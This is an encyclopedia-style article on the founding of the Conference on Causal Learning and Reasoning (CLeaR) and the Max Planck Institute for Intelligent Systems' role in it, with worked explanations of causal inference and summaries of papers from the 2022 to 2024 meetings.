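# The Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR) and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' part in founding it

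## Causal machine learning and where it was published before 2022

The Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR) is a small annual peer-reviewed conference on causality in machine learning and statistics, first held in April 2022. Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) in Tübingen, Germany, chaired the first meeting with Caroline Uhler and Kun Zhang. His department had by then worked on causality for about fifteen years. Researchers in this field study how changing one quantity would affect another, which is a harder question than whether the two are correlated.

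### Storks, births and land area

Countries with more storks also have more human births. Mooij, Peters and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data*, offer land area as an obvious explanation: a big country has room for more of both. Some invented numbers make this exact. Suppose that three rules produce the figures for every country:

- Area := 1 or 3 (in units of 100,000 square kilometres), with equal probability.
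- Storks := 100 × Area + noise, where the noise is +50 or −50 breeding pairs on the toss of a coin.
- Births := 200 × Area + noise, where the noise is +20 or −20 on the toss of another coin (in thousands a year).

The rules form a structural causal model, a set of equations that each specify how one variable arises from its direct causes and noise. The model's graph has arrows from area to storks and from area to births, but none between storks and births.

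Even so, storks and births have a correlation of 0.89 in these data. A country with 350 pairs of storks must be large, so it averages 600,000 births, while one with 50 pairs must be small and averages 200,000.

Now suppose that governments release or remove birds until every country has exactly 350 pairs. This is an intervention that sets a variable from outside and leaves the other equations unchanged. Other interventions change how the variable arises. The second rule becomes Storks := 350. The third rule does not contain storks, so births still average 400,000 across all countries. Observing 350 pairs therefore gives an answer of 600,000 births, while setting the number to 350 gives 400,000. Researchers write setting the number as do(Storks = 350), and Mooij and colleagues use this notation to define causation: X causes Y if the distribution of Y under do(X = x) differs from its distribution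 under do(X = x′) for some pair of values.

Causal effect estimation means measuring how much an intervention on one variable changes another. The effect of storks on births can be estimated from existing records, without intervening, provided that the records include each country's area. Small countries average 200,000 births whether they have 50 or 150 pairs of storks, and the average among large countries doesn't vary with the number of pairs either, so the effect of storks on births is zero.

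Causal discovery starts without a known graph and infers from data which variables cause which. Among countries of equal area, the numbers of storks and births are unrelated, which under standard assumptions rules out a direct arrow between them. Area might still cause both, or there might be a chain in which storks cause area and area causes births, or the reverse. All three graphs produce the same pattern in the data, so choosing between them takes outside knowledge, such as the fact that storks do not affect a country's area.

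A causal question is identifiable if ideal data and the stated assumptions determine its answer, up to named ambiguities. The effect of storks on births is identifiable if one assumes the common-cause graph and has records of area. Causal discovery, which has to infer the graph, can only narrow it to the three candidates. Without the area data it cannot do even that, because a model in which storks bring babies can reproduce the joint distribution of storks and births perfectly.

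### Why correlations stop working

A straight line through the invented data predicts 1,600 extra births for each extra pair of storks. It predicts well as long as new countries come from the same source as the old ones. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and most guarantees in machine learning depend on that condition. If somebody adds 100 pairs to every country, the line predicts an average of 560,000 births when the true average is still 400,000, and a larger sample of the old data would not have prevented the error.

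Real systems fail in the same way. In *Causality for Machine Learning*, Schölkopf (2019) describes an image classifier that cannot recognise a cow when it is standing on a beach, and a web shop that recommends a laptop to somebody looking for a laptop rucksack. Each purchase is equally informative about the other, so the correlation doesn't show that people buy the rucksack because they own the laptop. A recommendation is an intervention, so its effect depends on which purchase leads to the other.

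Schölkopf says he became interested in using causality to improve machine learning around 2009 or 2010, because of a story he calls an urban legend. In it, a neural network trained to classify tanks turns out to have relied on the weather or the time of day in the photographs. He hoped that a classifier with causal knowledge would ignore such accidental features, because causal mechanisms should stay the same when data is collected under different conditions.

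### Causality research in Tübingen before 2021

Dominik Janzing dates the group's beginning to 2003, when he was working on quantum information at the University of Karlsruhe and started a project on causal inference with a student, Xiaohai Sun. He asked Schölkopf, a friend from his student days, to supervise Sun jointly. In 2007 Janzing moved to the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, where he and Schölkopf founded a causal inference group. Schölkopf also recruited Jonas Peters as a student and Joris Mooij and Kun Zhang as postdocs. In 2011 Schölkopf was helping to found a new Max Planck institute, and by 2014 he, Janzing and Peters gave MPI-IS as their address. By then Mooij was at the University of Amsterdam, and Peters was also at ETH Zürich. By 2020 Zhang was at Carnegie Mellon University, as was Biwei Huang, who had written papers with him and Schölkopf since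 2016.

The group's best-known early problem was to tell cause from effect when there are only two variables. Conditional independence, used in the stork example, needs at least three, so the two-variable case requires an assumption about the equations. In an additive noise model, the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, Y = f(X) + N. If Y = X² + N with a little noise, the values of Y scatter around the curve by the same amount for every value of X. In the reverse direction, the scatter in X depends on Y: when Y is near 0, X is near 0, but when Y is near 1, X may be close to −1 or +1. No additive noise model therefore fits in that direction.

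In practice, one fits a curve in each direction, computes the residuals (the parts of the data that the curve does not explain), and chooses the direction in which the residuals depend less on the supposed cause. The asymmetry holds for almost all functions and noise distributions, but if the function is linear and both the cause and the noise are Gaussian, both directions fit equally well. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2009) extended the result to discrete variables in *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models*.

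Mooij and Janzing (2010), in *Distinguishing between cause and effect*, put together a first set of real-world pairs with an agreed causal direction, such as altitude and temperature. By 2014 Mooij and colleagues had 100 pairs from 37 datasets. The original additive-noise method got 63% of them right, plus or minus 10 points, compared with 50% for guessing. After correcting for having compared 37 methods, they judged the benchmark too small to show that any method beat chance. They also assumed there were no hidden common causes, though such causes fully explain the correlation in the stork example. The group had shown that a problem many people thought unsolvable can be solved under stated assumptions, but it did not yet have a tool that scientists could rely on.

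A second line of work concerned how causal direction affects ordinary machine learning. In semi-supervised learning, a program gets a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and the unlabelled ones carry information only about the distribution of the inputs. If the inputs cause the label, and the mechanism from cause to effect is independent of the distribution of the causes, the unlabelled examples are useless. If the label causes the input, as when a person thinks of a digit and then writes it, the distribution of images contains traces of the mechanism, and unlabelled examples can help. Schölkopf presented this prediction in an invited lecture at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS, now NeurIPS) in 2011, and a later check against published benchmark studies agreed with it. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted a paper on this prediction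 in 2012, though Schölkopf recalls that the decision was close. In 2022 ICML gave the paper an honourable mention for its test-of-time award, which was a first for a causality paper at a mainstream machine-learning conference, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Research Overview*.

The department applied the same reasoning as in the stork example to astronomy. Data from the Kepler space telescope showed the same patterns of noise for stars light years apart. The stars could not be influencing each other, so the telescope had to be the common cause. Schölkopf and his collaborators predicted each star's brightness from that of other stars and subtracted the prediction, which removed much of the telescope's noise. The search that followed found 36 planet candidates, and astronomers later confirmed 21 of them.

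### Causal representation learning

All of this work assumes that the variables, such as altitude and temperature, have already been chosen. A camera records pixels, and it makes little sense to ask whether one pixel causes another. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) made this gap between raw data and causal variables the centre of a research programme. Three of its seven authors, Schölkopf, Francesco Locatello and Stefan Bauer, had MPI-IS affiliations (Locatello was also at ETH Zürich). The other four were at Google Research or at Mila and the University of Montreal.

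Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn underlying, causally related variables from raw data such as images. An image is modeled as X = G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where S₁, …, Sₙ are a few causal variables, such as the positions of a finger and a cube, and G is an unknown function that turns them into pixels. The learner observes only X and has to recover both the causal variables and the structural equations that connect them.

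One design compresses an image into a few numbers, passes them through a structural causal model, and expands the result back into an image. It is trained to make the output match the input. With i.i.d. data, however, infinitely many choices of hidden variables reproduce the images equally well, so the right ones cannot be identified without further assumptions.

Schölkopf and colleagues propose assuming the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A mechanism is the conditional distribution of a variable given its direct causes. Under the principle, changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. They illustrate this with two datasets from weather stations, one from Austria and one from Switzerland. The two countries have different distributions of altitude, P(A), but P(T | A), the way temperature depends on altitude, should be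 nearly the same in both because the physics is the same. If the joint distribution is instead factored in the non-causal direction, into P(T) and P(A | T), both parts will differ between the countries.

From this they derive the "sparse mechanism shift" hypothesis that a small change in conditions alters only a few mechanisms. When a finger moves and a cube falls, many pixels change but only a couple of causal variables do. A learner with data from before and after such changes can therefore look for a description in which little has changed. Locatello and others had already proved that, with suitable training data, this can in theory be enough to separate the variables. But no method can separate variables that always change together in the data.

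*Causality in the human niche* (2025) treats the two parts of the principle as separate principles and disputes the one about information. Similar objects tend to share causal properties, so learning how one of them works does give information about the others. That seems right for door handles and dogs, for example. The objection doesn't affect the other part, that one can change a mechanism without disturbing the rest, and the sparse-shift hypothesis depends mainly on that part.

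A more practical objection is that a very large model, trained on enough varied data, might learn to handle interventions without any causal machinery. Schölkopf and colleagues raise this objection and concede that bigger models trained on bigger datasets often do well on benchmarks that test changed conditions. They reply that nobody can check in advance whether the data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the error under a new change can be arbitrarily large. This argument concerns the worst case, and how often that occurs is an empirical question the paper does not settle.

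The final version of *Toward Causal Representation Learning* appeared in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, an engineering journal, in May 2021. In March 2022, it was one of four background readings for McGill University's *Bellairs Invitational Workshop on Causal Inference and Representation Learning*.

### Where the papers appeared

Before 2022 many venues published causality papers, but few specialised in the subject. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) came closest. A 2010 paper from the Tübingen group on inferring causal direction won its prize for best student paper, and the publication list on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Causal Inference* page includes UAI's 2016 proceedings, co-edited by Janzing, and its 2020 proceedings, co-edited by Peters. The list also includes causality papers from NeurIPS, ICML, the International Conference on Learning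 Representations (ICLR) and the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS). Some results appeared in statistics journals. In 2016 Peters and two colleagues published a method in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for finding causes by looking for predictions that stay valid across conditions.

Work on learning representations was more concentrated at the large conferences. The organisers of the CRL Workshop, the first workshop on causal representation learning, held at UAI in 2022, published a reading list that included 37 works from before that year. Eleven had appeared at NeurIPS, and five each at UAI and ICLR. The organisers called the list non-exhaustive, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

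People who considered themselves causality researchers met at workshops. The announcement for a 2008 NIPS workshop, NeurIPS's *Causality*, described a community, mostly from statistics and philosophy, that had worked on causal discovery since the eighties and had "remained relatively small", but which machine-learning researchers were now joining. Guyon, Janzing and Schölkopf edited the proceedings (*Causality*), which included papers by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of the field, and the statistician Philip Dawid. In 2009 Janzing and Schölkopf helped to organise a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings, where Schölkopf first met Peter Spirtes of Carnegie Mellon, one of the founders of causal discovery. By 2020 there were several such events a year. Huang, Magliacane and colleagues (2020) ran one at NeurIPS, *Causal Discovery and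 Causality-Inspired Machine Learning*, with Zhang, Spirtes and Schölkopf among the ten organisers.

A separate conference could add permanence, since organisers have to propose a workshop afresh each time. It could also offer full publication, which many workshops do not. The CRL Workshop's *Call for Papers*, for example, describes the event as non-archival, which lets authors submit the same work to a conference elsewhere. This advantage is limited, because some workshops did publish their papers. Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), the open-access series that now carries CLeaR's papers, has volumes for the 2008 NIPS workshop and for a 2020 workshop on causal discovery, which *Preface* (Le, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces.

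Reviewing is probably the better argument for a specialised conference. Its chairs can choose referees who have judged identifiability proofs before, whereas a general conference may send a causality paper to referees who never have. ICML only narrowly accepted the 2012 paper that it later honoured, which is consistent with this concern, although many good papers on other subjects are narrowly accepted too.

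However, a new meeting would compete with UAI for papers and reviewers from a community that was not large. It would also have a narrower audience. A NeurIPS attendee who has never thought about interventions may stop at a causality poster by chance, but would not travel to a conference on causality. This was a drawback for researchers who argued that machine learning as a whole needs causal ideas.

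## How the conference was founded, 2021 to April 2022

### The call for papers

The call for papers for the first CLeaR was out by 7 August 2021. That day, a researcher who had agreed to be an area chair, overseeing the review of a batch of papers, posted it on the blog *Three-Toed Sloth* as *CLeaR 2022* (2021).

The organisers wrote that machine learning and statistics had supplied new tools for causal discovery and causal inference. Thinking about causes had in turn helped with problems in machine learning, such as fairness and coping with changed conditions. They did not explain why the subject needed its own conference. Zhang came closer to doing so in July 2022, in an interview for MBZUAI's *Creating certainty through uncertainty* (2022), where he complained that traditional machine learning largely overlooks causality. (MBZUAI is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence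 in Abu Dhabi, where he had a post by then.)

The call listed eleven topics. Several concerned causal discovery, including discovery in large datasets and benchmarks for testing it. Others were causal effect estimation, generative models, reinforcement learning, data from mixed sources, fairness and explainability, and real-world applications. Causal representation learning was not on the list, although the programme's main paper had come out in a journal that May. The closest topic was "unsupervised and semi-supervised deep learning connected to causality". The organisers also welcomed proof-of-concept work and encouraged authors to release their code and data.

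A shorter version, Schölkopf, Uhler and Zhang's *CFP*, went to UAI's mailing list. It set a deadline of 22 October 2021. Authors would get their reviews on 26 November, have a week to reply, and learn the decisions on 12 January 2022. The meeting dates, 11 to 13 April, were still tentative, and because of the pandemic the chairs hadn't decided whether anyone would attend in person.

Reviewing was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names, to stop reviewers from favouring well-known researchers. In its template for authors, CLeaR (2022) made an exception for area chairs, who knew the authors' names and could reveal them to a reviewer who asked during the reply period, if they thought a proper review required it. The template also limited the main text to 12 pages but allowed an appendix of any length. Authors had to include complete proofs, but reviewers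 would judge a paper mainly on the main text. This spared reviewers from checking everything in a field where the main result is often a long identifiability proof, but it meant that an error deep in an appendix could get through.

### Who founded it

Schölkopf, Uhler and Zhang signed the emailed call as "General and Program Chairs", so they ran both the conference and its selection of papers. Schölkopf was at MPI-IS, Uhler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Zhang at Carnegie Mellon. Others helped, including Liam Solus, an assistant professor in the Swedish research programme WASP, which announced his involvement in September (WASP, 2021).

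Zhang had been a postdoc in Schölkopf's group, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems counts him as an alumnus. Two of the three founding chairs therefore had ties to the Tübingen department, but only one worked there in 2021.

None of the three appears to have explained publicly whose idea the conference was. The closest to a first-hand account is Zhang's remark in the MBZUAI interview that "we established an annual CLeaR conference", but he did not say who "we" were. In his *Curriculum Vitae*, Schölkopf (2025) calls himself "co-chair of CLeaR'22" but, a few lines earlier, "co-founder" of a series of summer schools. This is weak evidence that he saw his role in CLeaR as smaller than a founder's, since he may have just added it to a list of conferences he had chaired.

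The conference's name suggests a link to Carnegie Mellon, where Zhang leads a research group also called CLeaR, for Causal Learning and Reasoning. The earliest news on the group's website, *CMU-CLeaR Group*, dates from November 2021, three months after the call. The group may have taken its name from the conference, or used the name before it had a website. Either way, Zhang evidently identified closely with the project.

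Amazon also claimed some of the credit. The week before the meeting, Amazon Science published *Amazon helps create first conference on causal learning and reasoning*, which introduced Schölkopf as an Amazon vice president and did not mention MPI-IS. He held that title in a part-time post from 2017 to 2023, but he had been a director at MPI-IS since 2011. Apart from his involvement, the only Amazon contribution the article describes is sponsorship, as one of three sponsors in the top tier. Much of the rest closely follows the wording of the call for papers. Sponsorship may well have mattered to a new conference with no income from earlier years, but it is weak support for the claim that Amazon helped create it.

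MPI-IS lists Schölkopf, Uhler and Zhang's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning (CLeaR 2022)* under its Empirical Inference department. Research institutes routinely list what their staff edit, so the entry shows that Schölkopf edited the proceedings as a member of the department, but not that the institute paid for anything. MPI-IS does not seem to have reported giving the conference money or staff. On this evidence, three researchers at three institutions founded CLeaR, and MPI-IS contributed through Schölkopf.

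### The meeting in Eureka

The conference took place as planned from 11 to 13 April 2022, at the Sequoia Conference Center in Eureka, a small city on the northern California coast. People could also attend online. *We are excited to sponsor and attend CLeaR 2023!*, a page by the software company causaLens, gives the attendance as more than 50 in person and several hundred online, and seems to reproduce the organisers' own words.

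The programme had nine talks and 40 posters. PMLR's *Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning* (2022), volume 177 of the series, contains 48 papers, one fewer than the number of presentations. They include proofs about causal discovery, a study of how children explore causes, and a simulated city for testing algorithms. According to ML Anthology's *CLeaR 2022*, Zhang co-wrote a paper on fairness with Zeyu Tang, and Peter Spirtes was an author of another paper.

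This was small for a machine-learning conference. UAI, itself considered small, had about 230 presentations that year. Zhang was also one of UAI's program chairs, so the two meetings shared organisers as well as competing for papers. But CLeaR was already much larger than a typical workshop with published papers. Le, Liu and colleagues (2022) report that a causal discovery workshop in Washington that August received eight submissions and published three.

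CLeaR seems to have been the first stand-alone conference for machine-learning researchers and statisticians that was devoted to causality and published its own volume of reviewed papers. Amazon Science called it "the first international conference on causal learning and reasoning", which is wrong if taken broadly. The Causal Data Science Meeting, which Hünermund and Kaminski (2022), in *Causal Data Science Meeting 2022*, describe as a dialogue between academics and business experts, is older than CLeaR and was already in its third year in 2022. Its edition that November drew more than 1,900 online attendees and had Judea Pearl among the speakers, according to Maastricht University's *Causal Data Science Meeting 2022*. Researchers in logic programming were also preparing their fourth workshop on causal reasoning, *CAUSAL 2022*.

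### Finding hidden variables by counting arrows

Causal representation learning was not on the list of topics, but some authors submitted work on it. In *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021) addressed the field's central problem, that infinitely many choices of hidden variables can reproduce the same raw data. They proposed choosing the variables that need the fewest causal arrows. Sébastien Lachapelle and several of his co-authors were in Montreal. A doctoral school that MPI-IS helps run supported one of the seven authors, Yash Sharma.

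An earlier version, *Discovering Latent Causal Variables via Mechanism Sparsity*, had appeared at ICML in 2021. Any reviewer who remembered it would have known who wrote the CLeaR submission, even if it was anonymous.

The paper's main example is a film of a tree, a robot and a ball. A person steers the robot remotely, and the learner gets the images and the commands but not the objects' positions. Each position depends on its own previous value. The robot's position also depends on the command and on the tree, which it may hit. The ball's position also depends on the robot, which can kick it, and on the tree, which it can bounce off. Nothing else affects the tree's position. On their conference poster, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2022) state the general assumption that objects usually interact with few others and actions typically affect few variables.

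A smaller invented case shows why this helps. Leave out the tree and suppose that the robot's position R and the ball's position B each drift with Gaussian noise, independently and by similar amounts. The command moves only the robot. A learner could describe the scene by R and B, or by two mixtures of them:

- U = (R + B)/√2
- V = (R − B)/√2

The noise in U and V is also Gaussian, independent and of the same size. A program that converts U and V back into R and B before drawing the scene will produce the same images, so both descriptions fit equally well, however much data there is. But a command that moves the robot by one metre changes only R in the first description, while in the second it changes both U and V by about 0.71 metres. The first description therefore needs one arrow from the command and the second needs two. Any other rotation of R and B also needs two, unless it only swaps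 them or reverses their signs. A learner that minimises the number of arrows will therefore recover R and B, up to order and sign. In the general result, it can recover the variables up to order and a change of units.

An influential earlier theory, published by Khemakhem and colleagues in 2020, could not handle this case. It could separate Gaussian variables if the size of their noise changed enough, but Lachapelle and colleagues consider such changes implausible for objects that move almost predictably.

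The theorem does not cover every sparse graph, because the pattern of the arrows matters more than how few there are. Each hidden variable must be the only one shared by some group of sets, where each set contains the causes of a variable, the effects of a variable, or the variables that an action affects. If one action affects variables 1 and 2, another affects 1 and 3, and a third affects 2 and 3, then any two of these sets share exactly one variable. All three variables can therefore be separated, even though no action affects just one. If every set that contained variable 1 or 2 contained both, the theorem would give no guarantee. The graph for the tree, robot and ball meets the condition, although it has six of the nine possible arrows between positions.

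Effects also have to vary enough. If the command always moved the robot and the ball by the same distance, U would change and V would not. The mixed description would then need one arrow and the true one two, so choosing the description with fewer arrows would give the wrong answer. This can't happen if, for example, the robot moves in proportion to the command and the ball in proportion to its square. Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that realistic systems are complicated enough to meet this condition.

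They also assume that each image determines the hidden variables. This fails when the ball rolls out of sight, since it could be behind the tree or the robot. A person would remember where the ball had been going, but the theory has no way to use earlier images to locate it.

To put the idea into practice, they trained a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress and reconstruct each observation. Further networks predict each hidden variable from the previous ones and from the actions. Every possible arrow has a switch, and when it is off, the network for that variable cannot use that input. Training maximises

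fit to the data − α × (number of arrows switched on),

where α sets the strength of the penalty, and arrows between variables and arrows from actions can have different values of α. Because gradual training cannot adjust a switch that is either on or off, the program learns the probability that each one is on.

Choosing α is difficult because in real use nobody knows the true variables, so nobody can check the answer. Lachapelle and colleagues trained the model from several random starting points and preferred the α that gave the most consistent results. They excluded values that left fewer than ten arrows, which were too few to separate all ten of their variables.

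The experiments used only artificial data. A random neural network turned ten hidden variables into 20 observed numbers, and each dataset had a million examples. In two of the four main datasets, the hidden variables depended only on their past values, and in the other two they depended only on ten actions. The researchers trained each model from five random starts and measured how well a linear formula could predict the true variables from the learned ones, and how strongly each true variable correlated with a single learned variable. Most rival methods scored high on the first measure and low on the second, because they had learned mixtures like U and V. On all four datasets, the new method did clearly better than its rivals with the penalty and about as well as them without it. The paper presents these scores as curves, not in a table.

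The failures also matched the theory fairly well. When the variables' dependence on their past was purely linear, the effects did not vary enough and the penalty did not help. On the other datasets that broke an assumption, it still helped, but less. In a further test with random graphs, it stopped helping when each possible arrow between different variables had a 75 percent chance of existing.

These results support the theorem but provide little evidence about robots with cameras, because none of the data were images. Some of the authors had begun experiments with images but had not finished them when the paper came out.

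Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024), in *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, later removed two of the CLeaR version's restrictions. The hidden variables no longer have to follow distributions from the exponential family, a large class that includes the Gaussian. The new theory also allows any graph in which variables do not affect each other within the same moment, and it predicts which variables will stay mixed if the graph cannot separate them all. In the film, for instance, the effect of the command is enough to isolate the robot's position, but the positions of the tree and the ball might remain mixed if the learner had no other information.

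The program is also now trained to keep the number of arrows below a limit, which is easier to interpret and tune than the earlier penalty for each arrow. Lachapelle and colleagues still used synthetic data in their experiments, but they cite two 2023 studies that applied similar ideas elsewhere, one by Lopez and colleagues in single-cell biology and one by Lei and colleagues with synthetic video. In both, models with separated variables and few arrows adapted faster to interventions that were not in their training data. The extended paper, Lachapelle and colleagues (2026), appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* four years after the meeting in Eureka and is 90 pages long.

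## The second and third meetings, Tübingen 2023 and Los Angeles 2024

### Tübingen, April 2023

The second meeting took place from 11 to 14 April 2023 at the Amazon Development Center in Tübingen, according to PMLR. MPI-IS is also based in the city.

The 2023 call for papers names Francesco Locatello and Peter Spirtes as general chairs, and Mihaela van der Schaar, Cheng Zhang and Dominik Janzing as program chairs. None of the founding chairs stayed on in either role. Two of the five new chairs had past ties to MPI-IS. Janzing had started the Tübingen causality group with Schölkopf, and Locatello had listed the institute as one of his affiliations on the 2021 paper on causal representation learning. Both had since moved to Amazon, Locatello at its Tübingen office. UAI's *Keynote Speakers* (2024) lists Janzing at Amazon Research in Germany. The other three chairs do not appear to have held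 posts at MPI-IS.

Schölkopf co-wrote three papers in the 2023 volume and Locatello four, two of them together. Four is a lot for a general chair at a small conference, but the call allowed only the program chairs to see authors' names, and none of the three program chairs published in the volume. In 2022, area chairs could see the names too. The 2023 call also let authors keep an accepted paper out of the proceedings and publish a one-page abstract instead, with a link to the full text elsewhere.

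On the Monday after the conference, a three-day workshop on causal representation learning began in Tübingen. CLeaR's call still did not list that subject by name. According to the *Workshop Schedule*, Schölkopf gave the first talk, "What is Causal Representation Learning?" At least five of the 24 posters had the same titles as papers in that year's CLeaR volume, and several speakers also had papers in it. The workshop was probably a separate event, since the schedule does not mention CLeaR, but the dates evidently suited people who had already travelled to Tübingen.

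### Naming an action from two pictures

*Causal Triplet* (Liu, Alahi and colleagues, 2023), a poster at both events, introduced a benchmark for how well causal representation learning works on realistic images. It consists of image pairs that show a scene before and after an action. Yuejiang Liu did most of the work as an intern at Amazon. Six of the seven authors gave Amazon's Tübingen office as an address and only Schölkopf gave MPI-IS, though MPI-IS lists the paper under his department.

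Earlier benchmarks mostly showed one or a few simple objects from a fixed camera. Many methods also assumed that the two images differ only in what the intervention changed. That rarely holds outside a simulation. A person who opens a fridge, for example, also moves their head and may block the view with an arm. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed the camera angle and other features of the whole scene to change, while the action affected only one or a few properties of an object.

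The model's task is to name the action. The data include 100,000 pairs from simulated homes, where seven actions (open, close, turn on, turn off, clean, dirty and break) apply to 24 types of object. Another 2,632 pairs come from videos of people in real kitchens.

Some test images resemble the training images. Others show familiar objects and actions in new combinations. For example, a model trained on pictures of laptops opening and televisions breaking might have to recognise that a laptop has broken. The rest show types of object that were not in the training data. A model that has learned what breaking does to an object should handle both new combinations and new types of object, because the effect of an action stays the same when the mix of objects changes.

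| Test and model | Accuracy on familiar conditions | Accuracy on new conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **One simulated object, new combinations** | | |
| Standard network | 96% | 36% |
| With penalty for encoding the object | 95% | 41% |
| With penalty for unrelated changes | 96% | 47% |
| **Several simulated objects, new object types** | | |
| Standard network | 83% | 30% |
| Changed object marked in advance | 90% | 42% |
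| Model finds the objects itself | 66% | 21% |
| **Real kitchens, new object types** | | |
| Standard network | 42% | 17% |
| Internet-trained model, regions averaged | 47% | 24% |
| Internet-trained model, regions matched | 52% | 27% |

The standard network failed on new combinations because it had learned a shortcut. If laptops only open in the training data, recognising a laptop is enough to get the answer. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a second classifier to identify the object from the network's internal summary of the action, and it was right 87% of the time.

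They tried two remedies. One penalises the network if its summary of the action reveals the object. The other applies the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis by dividing the description of each image into blocks and penalising any change in the blocks that the action should not affect. Both raised accuracy on new combinations, but the scores varied by 13 to 18 points over ten runs, so the five-point gain from the first remedy could easily be chance. The second remedy raised accuracy more, but it requires somebody to label which blocks each action affects, and that information is hard to get for real videos.

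Scenes with several objects were harder. Accuracy on new types of object rose from 30% to 42% when the researchers used the simulator's data to mark the object that had changed, but accuracy fell to 21% when they used a method that divides the image into objects by itself. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because they adjusted the standard network to the task but kept the object-finding part fixed. Still, the object-finding part produced blurry reconstructions of the scenes, which suggests that it had not separated the objects well. Causal structure seems to help a model that already has it, but the methods of 2023 could not reliably find it in realistic images.

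The kitchen results also give some support to the objection that large models may do well without causal machinery. Switching to a model trained on internet data raised accuracy on new objects from 17% to 24%, even with all its regions averaged. Matching regions between the two images, which uses the idea that only a few things change, added another three points. The models differ in design as well as training data, so the comparison is rough.

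### Los Angeles, April 2024

The third meeting was in Los Angeles from 1 to 3 April 2024. Locatello and Vanessa Didelez edited the proceedings, PMLR's *Causal Learning and Reasoning* (2024). Didelez was at the Leibniz Institute for Prevention Research and Epidemiology in Bremen. Locatello had left Amazon for the Institute of Science and Technology Austria by the time he gave his NeurIPS talk, *Identifiability lessons learned scaling up causal discovery and causal representation learning* (2023).

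The two editors were probably the program chairs, since the program chairs had edited the previous volume. Neither the proceedings nor the announcement, *CFP for CLeaR 2024 (Conference on Causality and Reasoning)* (Kusner, 2023), names the general chairs. Kusner and Mingming Gong signed the announcement as communications chairs.

Schölkopf has no paper in the 2024 volume, though Uhler, Kun Zhang and Janzing each have one. This is weak evidence about MPI-IS as a whole, because the volume's contents page does not list authors' institutions.

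### Testing whether a network follows an algorithm

The volume includes a paper that Atticus Geiger had presented at the Tübingen workshop a year earlier. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked how to tell whether a neural network solves a task by following a particular algorithm. All five authors were at Stanford.

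A neural network is a structural causal model, since an equation computes each neuron's value from the values of earlier neurons. An algorithm is a much smaller causal model, and it is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on the algorithm's variables has the same effects as matching interventions inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, which researchers have also used to study weather patterns and human brains. CLeaR had already published two papers on causal abstraction in 2023.

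Geiger and colleagues' main example is a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. Given four objects, is "a = b" true or false in the same way as "c = d"? For (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) the answer is yes, and for (A, B, C, C) it is no. A natural algorithm has three steps:

- L := 1 if a = b, otherwise −1.
- R := 1 if c = d, otherwise −1.
- Answer := yes if L = R, otherwise no.

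A network could give the right answers without computing L or R. The test is to copy part of its internal state from one input, the source, to another, the base. If the base is (A, A, B, B) and the source is (C, D, E, F), the answer to both is yes. In the algorithm, replacing the base's L with the source's makes L −1 while R stays 1, so the answer changes to no. If the network stores L somewhere, copying that part of its state from the source to the base should also change its answer to no. Copying the source's answer could not produce this change, because that answer is also yes.

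The difficulty is to know which part to copy. Earlier methods looked for a separate group of neurons for each variable, but a network may spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose that an invented network has two neurons in one layer:

- H₁ = (L + R)/√2
- H₂ = (R − L)/√2

It outputs yes if H₁ is further from zero than H₂, which is correct for every input. The base gives the state (1.41, 0) and the source gives (−1.41, 0). Copying H₁, H₂ or both leaves the output at yes, so a search through the neurons would miss L.

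Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (H₁ − H₂)/√2 and (H₁ + H₂)/√2, which equal L and R. In these coordinates, the base is (1, 1) and the source is (−1, −1). Copying only the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (−1, 1). Rotating back gives the neuron state (0, 1.41), and the network outputs "no", as the algorithm predicts.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues proposed, learns it. For a rotation Q, each swap produces

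new state = Q⁻¹(keep(Q × base state) + copy(Q × source state)),

where "copy" retains the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and "keep" does the opposite. The program makes many swaps, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's, and gradually adjusts Q to reduce the disagreement. The network itself does not change. Researchers still have to choose the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable, although *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to learn the number as well, and applied it to a language model called Alpaca.

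The score is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. On the equality task, guessing would score about 50%.

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three layers of 16 or 32 neurons. The networks solved the task perfectly, even with objects that were not in the training data. In the first layer of the 16-neuron network, the best rotation scored 100%. The best result from searching groups of neurons was 60%, and the neurons closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. The rotation scored at most 57% in the second layer and did no better than guessing in the third.

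They tested an alternative algorithm too, which stores the identity of the first object and does everything else in one final step. This algorithm also solves the task, but it scored only about 50% in the first layer. They also could not find the first object's identity within the part of the state that held L. The network seems to have computed whether the objects were equal and discarded their identities. The published scores are the best of three runs on the data used to learn the rotation, which could have inflated them, but a later replication found a similar pattern on new data.

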